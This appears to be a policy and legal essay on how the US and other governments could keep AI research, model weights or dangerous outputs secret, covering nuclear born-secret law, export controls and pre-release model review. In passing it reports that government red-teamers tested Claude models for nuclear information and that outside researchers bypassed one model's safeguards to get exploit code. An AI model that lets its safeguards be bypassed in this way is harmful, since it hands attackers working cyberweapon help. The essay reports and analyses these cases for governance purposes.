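The government then dropped the case as moot because the information was already public. The Seventh Circuit's order in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), issued on 1 October, consists of the word "dismissed". *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, and the Justice Department announced the next year that it would not prosecute anyone.

No appeals court has ruled on whether the government can suppress born-secret information. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still serves as precedent, but it is one trial judge's ruling on a preliminary motion, and no other court has to follow it. The case is better evidence of how suppression works in practice than of what the law allows. The injunction restrained Morland but could not stop other people from working with the same public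 material, and by suing him the government confirmed to foreign weapons programs that he was right.

### Whether a model can contain or communicate Restricted Data

A chatbot trained on public text can do roughly what Morland did, and Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the law could treat it the same way. A model that writes out instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. Zhang and Henderson think the chance of liability is high, and that the secretary of energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs.

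Zhang and Henderson use a student's work to judge when this becomes realistic. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, hoping to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards. They write that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. If an undergraduate could produce work that the government would classify in 1976, so could a model with an undergraduate's grasp of physics, and frontier models passed that level some time ago.

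Zhang and Henderson go further and suggest that a model's weights might be born secret. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through its own service, where it can filter the answers, so perhaps only an unfiltered answer would be Restricted Data. The developer of an open model publishes the weights, so users can remove any safeguards. If the public could retrieve nuclear information from those weights, the model, or at least the part that holds the information, may have been secret since training put the information there.

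The Act's intent requirement is an obstacle to both claims, because a private person must at least have "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson reply that Warren hardly examined what Morland and his editors believed. Once he had found the article harmful, he largely assumed that they had reason to believe it was. By the same reasoning, a court could find that AI developers had reason to believe their models were dangerous, especially if they had publicly warned of the danger. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that frontier models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in the nuclear domain, among others.

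They are right about Warren, but the case of *The Progressive* differs from that of an AI company. The magazine's editors had a finished text and meant to print it even though officials had told them twice, by telephone and in person, that it contained secrets. A company whose chatbot answers a user's question usually does not know that the answer exists. A general warning shows that the company knows of a type of risk, but it hardly shows that the company had reason to believe that a particular answer *will* help a foreign power, as the statute requires. A conviction on these facts seems unlikely.

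An injunction against releasing open weights is more plausible. Suppose government experts test a model before its release, get it to produce a weapon design and tell the developer so in an official letter. If the developer still plans to publish the weights, its position is close to that of *The Progressive* in March 1979. The developer knows what it is about to release and has the government's view of the danger in writing, and a court can act before the damage occurs.

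The government would then have to show where in the model the information is. In Morland's case it could mark the offending passages. A model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers cannot in general identify the ones that hold a given fact, so classifying only those weights is not practical at present. The model may also have learned enough physics and engineering to derive a design on request without storing one, as Taylor derived the power of the bomb from a photograph. If being able to derive a secret counted as possessing it, the doctrine would also cover every sufficiently good physicist, yet nobody would say that Taylor was Restricted Data before he did the calculation.

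Models also give wrong answers. Warren noted that the public literature suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, none of which matched the American one. A model might likewise produce ten designs, one of them correct, and a user without access to the secret could not tell which. If the government identified the correct one in open court, it would disclose the most valuable part of the secret. The Argonne scientists accused it of doing this in 1979.

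If a court accepted that weights can be Restricted Data, a doctrine meant for bomb designs could make a general-purpose AI model secret. Nobody can cleanly remove the nuclear information from the weights, so the whole file would be secret, including all its information about medicine, law or programming. Current regulations would require the Department of Energy to announce such a decision about a private company's model, but a notice as brief as the one for SILEX might reveal nothing about what the model could do.

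States might also lose some of their power. The Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving state law in this area, and Zhang and Henderson think it may already preempt state rules on nuclear information risks. Their example is SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024 that would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties with nuclear or other weapons.

They end up doubting their own approach. If ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, they write, governments should perhaps put more effort into stopping people from acting on the information than into restricting it. Until then, they want the government to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises a nuclear secrecy question. Informal conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but not for the smaller ones that will later build equally capable models.

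### Testing and filtering for nuclear information

The largest developers do have such conversations. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The agency's experts red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to break its safeguards, and later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose what they found.

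The classified setting let government experts check whether the model knew nuclear secrets, which a company cannot easily do itself because its staff do not know them. The experts can recognize a correct answer but cannot explain to uncleared staff why it is correct. To get around this, after a year of testing, the NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and wrote it at a classification level that let Anthropic's team use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations automatically.

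Anthropic published the results in August 2025. It could not show the NNSA its users' conversations, so it generated artificial ones, and the NNSA checked their labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the questions about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2 percent of the conversations correctly.

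These are good results on an easy test. Judging from the percentages, about three-quarters of the artificial conversations were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms among those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be 3 or 4 percent. At that rate, the classifier would raise many more false alarms than real catches in actual use, because harmless nuclear questions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. When Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged people who were discussing the news after events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were asking deliberately alarming questions and did not know it was running. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes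 that companies still struggle to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants a bomb.

None of this required anyone to decide whether a model or its answers are Restricted Data, which probably suits both sides. The arrangement works only for closed models, since a developer that publishes its weights cannot monitor what people ask. Filtering helps a developer's legal position because it is good evidence that the company does not want to spread nuclear secrets, but if the NNSA tells the company that its model can produce them, the company can no longer plead ignorance. The public knows that the tests took place and how well the filter scored, but not how much the unfiltered models can reveal about building nuclear weapons.

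### A born-secret law for AI research

Congress could make certain AI research a protected category of its own, which would avoid the question of whether a model's weights contain nuclear information. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined how such a law would fare in court. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and Alex Mark did most of the research as an outside fellow. They consider research classification sound policy, so their doubts about its legality are more credible. However, when the institute posted a version of the work as Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), it called the analysis a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise.

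Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects AI research at universities and probably at companies too, though courts may give commercial research weaker protection. A secrecy label does not by itself violate that protection. Officials had classified the Pentagon Papers long before the *New York Times* obtained them, and the prior restraint came only when the government asked a court to stop publication. A born-secret law for AI would likewise be tested when a researcher insisted on publishing and the government sought an injunction. The government could instead prosecute the researcher after publication, but Mark and Scher note that it seldom does this with classified information, because a trial may expose more of what it wants to hide.

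To get the injunction, the government would have to meet the test in Justice Potter Stewart's Pentagon Papers opinion and show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Warren described this as the test of two justices, and the others in the majority applied different standards, so a later court would have some room to choose.

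Mark and Scher doubt that AI research could meet the test without hard evidence. Everyone in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but there had been no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers when they wrote in September 2025. Evidence of dangerous abilities has grown since, including the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic reported for its Mythos model, but it concerns finished models. A paper on a better training method harms nobody until someone with enough chips uses it to build a model and someone misuses that model. Very few AI papers could meet the test if courts take "direct" and "immediate" literally, but many could if courts follow Warren, who found it enough that an article might speed up a foreign program. Warren's disparity-of-risk argument would also appeal to anyone who thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, though it would be no sounder for AI than it was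 in 1979.

AI research includes code as well as papers, and the main precedent on code is *Bernstein v. Department of State*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The government treated encryption software as a munition, so he needed a license. He argued that this requirement was a prior restraint on academic speech. In 1996 a federal district court agreed that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals later declined to extend this to object code, the version that runs on a machine, because it instructs a computer and does not communicate with people. The case ended before the Supreme Court could consider it, and Mark and Scher stress that it binds no court today.

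Applied to AI, the distinction would protect training algorithms much better than weights. Engineers write the algorithms in ordinary programming languages, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. Nobody reads weights or argues about them number by number, so Mark and Scher liken them to object code. A critic could answer that a language model's whole function is to produce expression, so it is odd to treat its weights as mere machinery. The strength of that objection depends partly on whether a model's outputs are protected speech, which scholars also dispute. Salib argues that they are not, but acknowledges that several others see them as the speech of the programmers, the users or even the AI itself.

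Courts have also upheld limits on code they were willing to treat as speech when the government aimed to control what the code does. Mark and Scher cite cases on circumventing copyright protection and on designs for untraceable guns. In 2008 an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions argued that code is speech, and the court let the charges stand. A law aimed at what model weights can do might also survive. A law banning papers on a topic would target content directly, which courts tolerate least.

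No agency could create such a system on its own authority. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing law authorizes anyone to classify private AI research. Companies may still comply without being legally compelled. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that in 2026 the White House influenced a model's release without relying on any law, because Anthropic did not want to worsen its relations with the government.

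Even with a statute, rulemaking could be too slow. A major federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment and another 90 days in final review. Together these steps can take seven to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. That is about as long as the average gap between American and Chinese models in Epoch AI's index, so a rule to protect a new technique might take effect just as rivals caught up. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive these procedures, and an exemption for military matters might apply anyway. A born-secret law would avoid much of the delay because its definition would apply to each discovery at once, but that definition would have to be right from the start.

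Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for models to do better in court than a born-secret law. Judges accept licensing of speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can appeal to a court, and the government has to justify a refusal. A born-secret law has trouble meeting these conditions because the restriction begins before any official has looked at the work.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

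*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful because it can show that a policy which worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI, and why.

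The difference between AI and nuclear weapons that most weakens the case for a born-secret AI law is that AI secrets are harder to define. Someone who draws up a bomb design knows what it is. A law covering "all data concerning" advanced AI would include much ordinary mathematics and computer science, and a narrower law limited to dangerous advances would require researchers to recognize the danger at the moment of discovery, which they often can't do. The same training technique may improve a model's translation and its hacking, and its effects may become clear only after someone has used it on a very large model. Information cannot sensibly be secret from creation if nobody can tell at that point that the law covers it. The government's policy on new methods of isotope separation, under which secrecy begins only when a method shows "reasonable potential", would fit AI better, but someone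 would have to keep watching the research and decide when that point has arrived.

Dual use is a less serious problem for secrecy than critics suggest. Nuclear knowledge also has civilian uses, but officials could release much of what reactor builders needed while keeping bomb designs secret, because the two kinds of knowledge are partly separate. Harmless and dangerous uses of AI are much harder to separate because the same weights serve both, so secrecy would block far more harmless work. This is a reason to restrict less, but it does not show that restriction is impossible.

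A state could still keep some AI work secret even though the basic methods are already public. The basic physics of fission was public too, and the government kept weapon designs and enrichment methods secret for decades. Leading AI companies already keep many of their recent methods to themselves, and a state would care mostly about those. But secrecy would be harder to maintain for AI than for nuclear weapons. In 1946 nearly all nuclear weapons knowledge was inside a government project, whereas AI expertise is spread across companies, universities and countries that American law cannot reach. Morland and Hansen showed that capable outsiders can work out secrets from public material. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from that project that key ideas about AI would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, and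 that rival teams would stay close behind.

Physical barriers limit the use of published AI research more than the use of leaked weights. Warren wrote that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in the basement, and secrecy about bomb designs could be imperfect because plutonium and enriched uranium were so hard to get. Mark and Scher warn that the barriers to AI development are much lower and may keep falling as methods become more efficient. For now, though, training a frontier model still takes enormous numbers of chips, so a published method is somewhat like a published bomb design, of little use without an industry behind it. Leaked weights are more like a finished bomb, because whoever gets them can run the model with far less hardware than training required and can copy it for others.

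Lower barriers make secrecy harder to maintain but easier to justify in court, because releasing dangerous weights could cause much more direct harm than Morland's article. A statute limited to the weights of the most capable models would be easier to define, and to defend under the First Amendment, than one covering research. It would leave scientists free to publish their methods but prevent the release of open models that outsiders can test without permission.

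## Legal powers that could hide AI work without a new statute

Congress has not passed a born-secret law for AI, so the US government would have to use powers meant for other purposes to keep a company's AI work secret. Officials can classify work they pay for, buy a company or give it compulsory orders, put a secrecy order on a patent application, or restrict exports.

A hypothetical example helps compare these powers. A private American company, using its own money and chips, finds a training method that makes its models twice as capable at the same cost. The company has no government contract and has told nobody outside the company about the method.

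The government would first have to find out about the method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to detect every cluster that small. Proving that a method works at full scale takes far more chips, but frontier companies run large experiments all the time, so one more would not stand out.

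### Classified contracts

The government can most reliably keep AI work secret by funding it, because ordinary classification then applies and the company agrees in advance to protect the results. The company obtains a security clearance for its facilities, and the agency gives it a form listing which parts of the job are classified. Foreign citizens cannot normally get a clearance, which is a problem for AI companies because many of their researchers come from abroad.

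If the company had found its method under such a contract, and the agency's guide treated training techniques as secret, the company's staff would have had to mark the work as secret and secure it the same day. An employee who leaked it could face up to ten years in prison under the main disclosure section of the Espionage Act.

But the company used its own money. The National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, the government's rulebook for contractors, covers information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract. The government can classify that information only if the information incorporates classified material the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. Neither condition holds in the example, so the method stays outside the classification system. The rule also helps clarify what "control" means in the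 executive order, because paying for one of a company's projects does not give the government control over the others.

The answer is less clear for a company that does both classified and commercial work. If the engineers who found the method had earlier seen secret test results showing which training data made a model better at hacking, an agency could argue that the method incorporates what they learned. The company would have trouble proving otherwise, since much of the evidence would be classified too.

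Outsiders may never hear of a classified contract. Procurement rules let an agency skip the usual public notice if that notice would compromise national security. A 1977 provision of securities law also lets an agency head, acting with presidential authority, excuse a cooperating company from ordinary bookkeeping duties on national security matters. Contracts are limited as a secrecy power mainly because the company has to agree to them.

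### Buying, seizing or directing a company

If the government cannot classify the method because it does not own it, it could buy the method. The purchase would give the government the proprietary interest that the contractor rules require, and an official could classify the method the next day. Staff who already knew the method would be harder to silence than new recruits, because they had never signed anything with the government. Buying a whole company would be much harder to keep secret than buying a method. When the government agreed to take a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, Intel announced the terms to its investors.

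If the owners refuse to sell, the president needs a statute. In April 1952 Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, that he could not do this without authority from Congress. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill an order for the armed forces, and the owner can go to prison for up to three years. But the act covers "articles or materials", a term that applies more clearly to ammunition than to a training method.

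The owners could also claim compensation for a seizure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose, so the company could sue over the loss of the method itself. The public would probably learn from such a lawsuit at least that the government had taken something.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept contracts necessary for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders, but it does not authorize seizure. Willful refusal can bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A company can ask the Commerce Department, which runs the main priority system, for an exception and can appeal within the department, but it must comply in the meantime. Most of the Act is temporary and expires unless Congress keeps extending it.

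Officials could probably use the Act to make the company serve the military first with the models it already sells. They would have more trouble getting the method, because the department's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. An unpublished training technique reasonably fits that description. The government could change that regulation or demand information instead. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the Act to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their largest models, but Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

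The Act does not prohibit a company from discussing its own research or an order it has received. Its confidentiality rule protects information that companies hand over by binding the officials who receive it. Officials could therefore use the Act to obtain the method, but not to hide it from anyone else. To keep the method secret, they would have to combine the Act with a classified contract. They probably could not force an unwilling company into one, because clearances depend on agreements that the company and its employees have to sign.

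### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government silence a private inventor. The patent office screens every new application, including provisional ones, for subjects that may affect national security, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. Defense agencies then examine the sensitive applications. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. This power extends to inventions that the government neither owns nor controls, as the Federation of American Scientists has stressed.

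A secrecy order lasts one year, but agencies can have it renewed for further years (Federal Register, 2025). The inventor may petition for permission to disclose the invention, appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation. Anyone who knows of the order and willfully discloses the invention risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the inventor can lose the right to a patent.

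The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 5,784 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2017. The latest count, in the patent video *Your patent sucks*, is 6,543. Most orders cover inventions developed with government support. New "John Doe" orders, which cover inventions in which the government has no property interest, fell from 39 in fiscal 2017 to 18 in fiscal 2025. The government releases the totals but not its current criteria, and the most recent public list of sensitive technologies dates from 1971. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the orders concerns AI.

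In 1978 the government lifted two secrecy orders within months of imposing them, after objections. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had applied for one on a voice scrambler. In April the government imposed secrecy orders on both applications at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Davida's chancellor protested, and Nicolai's group went to the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

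The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, later described the Davida order as a well-meaning attempt to hold a line that open research had already crossed. He said his staff had disagreed about the danger in Nicolai's case, and he had chosen to err on the side of national security. No court ruled on either order. They were lifted mainly because of publicity, which inventors who depended on the agency for contracts would have been less likely to seek.

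The company with the training method can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent, which it probably would not want anyway. The patent office would eventually publish the method, rivals could use it undetected in their own data centers, and US courts are reluctant to allow patents on abstract algorithms. If the company did apply, an order could bar it from disclosing the method, but probably not from using it internally.

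### Export controls on weights and know-how

Export controls can restrict the sharing of an AI method even without a contract or a patent application. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need a license to leave the country. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, including one of its own employees, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

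These rules limit who may receive information but do not make it secret from Americans, and they generally exempt technology that its owner has already made freely available to the public. The company could therefore escape them by publishing the method, but every competitor would then have it too. If officials tried to stop the publication, they would raise the same free-speech dispute as the Bernstein case.

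For a time, model weights had their own entry on the control list. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress, required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau says nobody ever enforced the rule.

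The bureau can still control a particular company's technology by sending it an "is informed" letter, which says that the company now needs a license for certain activities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the government does not publish these letters and used them fairly regularly for chip exports to China. A recipient may disclose its letter, as Nvidia did in 2022 when it told investors about new limits on its sales.

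Such a letter could bar the company from sharing its method with any foreign national without a license, including those on its own research team. The company could appeal to an under secretary of commerce. Because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, a company that sued would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

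### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the government used an "is informed" letter to control access to an AI model for the first time. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

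On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on voluntary model review, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

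Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers the letter cited. The first lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that the department had never used the first power before. The letter also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

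The government did not publish the letter. The public learned of it because Anthropic announced it the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and because Reuters and Bloomberg obtained copies within days. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter contained no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary.

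Accounts of the reason for the order conflict. Anthropic traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, and every one it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the bypass as a cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* instead attributed the order to concern that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Anthropic's tests are specific, but the company had a large commercial interest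 in the result. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether officials overreacted or knew something more.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had similar trouble and pieced together the letter's legal form from public accounts and conversations with experts. On 18 June they sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They wanted to see the technical evaluations behind the letter and asked whether any other AI developer had received such a letter.

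The order's weakest legal point was the idea that someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer but never obtains the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

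In distillation, a foreign lab asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that access might therefore amount to a slow transfer of the technology. But the regulations do not treat the release of object code as a deemed export, even though an engineer can work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, that some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology. This could justify blocking those answers, but it would justify cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which was the factual point in dispute.

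No court decided the question, and the controls ended through negotiation. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned. On 26 June a second letter lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the requirements again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

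By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. If any of that research is done under contract, officials could classify the results.

Outsiders noticed the June order immediately because customers lost a product. A letter about an unreleased model, or about the training method in the example, would affect only the company's staff, and a company that wanted good relations with the government might not disclose it. The government's legal position would also be stronger, because the deemed-export rule is meant to control transfers of technical knowledge, such as explaining a training method to a foreign colleague.

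### The training method under each power

| | Classified contract | Purchase or seizure | Defense Production Act | Invention Secrecy Act | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Company accepts secret work | Owners agree to sell, or a statute allows seizure | President finds an order necessary for national defense | Patent application that an agency considers harmful to disclose | Transfer abroad or to a foreign national of an item that needs a license |
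| Who is bound | Company and cleared staff | Company under its new control | Company that receives the order | Inventor and others who know of the order | Anyone transferring the item |
| Purely private work | Only if it contains classified information or the government acquires an interest | Yes | Yes, but with no duty of silence | Yes | Yes, unless already public |
| Maximum prison term | Ten years under the main disclosure section | Three years for refusing certain military orders | One year | Two years | 20 years |
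| Appeal | Inside the executive branch | Courts, including for compensation | Commerce Department, then courts on limited grounds | Secretary of commerce; compensation claim | Under secretary of commerce, then courts on limited grounds |
| What becomes public | Possibly nothing | Usually the purchase or lawsuit | Only what the company or government chooses to disclose | Yearly totals | General rules, but not letters |
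| Result for the method | Out of reach | Government can classify it once it owns it | Government may learn of it but cannot silence the company | Secret only if the company seeks a patent | Closed to foreigners, open to Americans |

The powers are more effective in combination. An export letter could discourage the company from sharing the method while officials negotiated to buy it, and officials could classify the method after the sale. None of these steps would need a new law, but the company would have to agree to the sale.

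### Britain, China and the European Union

Britain has a nuclear secrecy rule that also applies to private individuals. Under the Atomic Energy Act 1946, anyone who knowingly passes on a description of an atomic energy plant, or of a process used in one, without the government's consent can go to prison for up to five years. The rule is narrower than the American one, which covers "all data". It exempts information that is already public, and the minister may not refuse consent if the information is unimportant for defense.

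For AI, the more relevant British law is the Official Secrets Act 1989, which punishes damaging disclosures by officials and government contractors and can also apply to people who pass on the leaked information. It protects information that originates with the government, so it would not cover the company's method. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts, which dealt with spying. Under the 2023 Act, someone who makes an unauthorized disclosure of a trade secret to benefit a foreign power can face up to 14 years in prison, even if the secret is wholly private.

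China's revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since 1 May 2024, lists science and technology among the subjects of state secrets. Authorities still have to designate a secret, so research is not born secret. But the law defines state secrets by their bearing on national security and national interests, whether or not the state owns or paid for the information. If it is unclear whether something is a state secret, the secrecy administration decides. A Chinese company would therefore have much less protection from classification than an American company with the same training method.

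The EU's AI Act can hide AI work only by exempting it from disclosure duties. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. A commercial developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must document its training methods and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. If a European government had a company build a system only for its intelligence service, the Act would not require such documentation, and national law would determine who could talk about the system.

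## Secrecy through voluntary model review and requests to companies

An AI company may keep its own work secret for any reason, including a request from an official. When it agrees to such a request, its employment contracts bar staff from disclosing the work, the government issues no order that anyone could publish, and outsiders have no decision to challenge in court. In 2026 the US government asked companies to let it examine models before their release, and later asked them to stop research on breaking encryption.

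### The review process in Executive Order 14409

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June, and the Federal Register printed it three days later. Much of the order deals with defending government networks. Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave officials 60 days to set up a review.

The review starts with a benchmark, a standard set of tests. The order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities", such as how well they can break into computer systems. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, are jointly responsible for developing it. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the order would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking.

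Officials then set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers, CISA and others. The wording leaves unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models have reached it, but either way an intelligence agency makes the main decision. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how close its model came to the threshold.

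The company still owns the model and can publish its own test results. The government can classify its results under the ordinary rules because it produced them. The company may therefore be free to describe the model's capabilities while the most expert assessment of them is classified.

A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, would normally get a model before the public does, so officials could see it well over a month before ordinary customers. News reports usually describe the period as 30 days before public release. The access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which protect the developer's trade secrets but probably also prevent an official who finds something alarming in a model from telling the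 public. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together.

The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. It also gives nobody a right to sue, so a company that disagreed with its model's designation could not rely on the order in court.

In a July briefing for lawmakers, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days proved too short. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target. Before the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for early access to their models. Like the order, those agreements did not provide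 for public transparency about the tests.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA therefore helps decide how the government treats new models and is also one of the agencies that want to use them.

### The unpublished framework

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which sets out how developers take part. Many observers expected to be able to read the framework. On 3 August a White House official said officials had completed it by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official said only that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going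 to broadcast them to everyone".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group. Citing unnamed sources, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies among those attending. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google, but one of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were in the room when the group discussed the framework itself.

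Companies at the meeting could not keep, scan or photograph the final version of the Trump AI framework and have since relied largely on memory, according to the sources for Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). This is an odd arrangement, because a company that is unsure whether it has complied cannot look up the rule.

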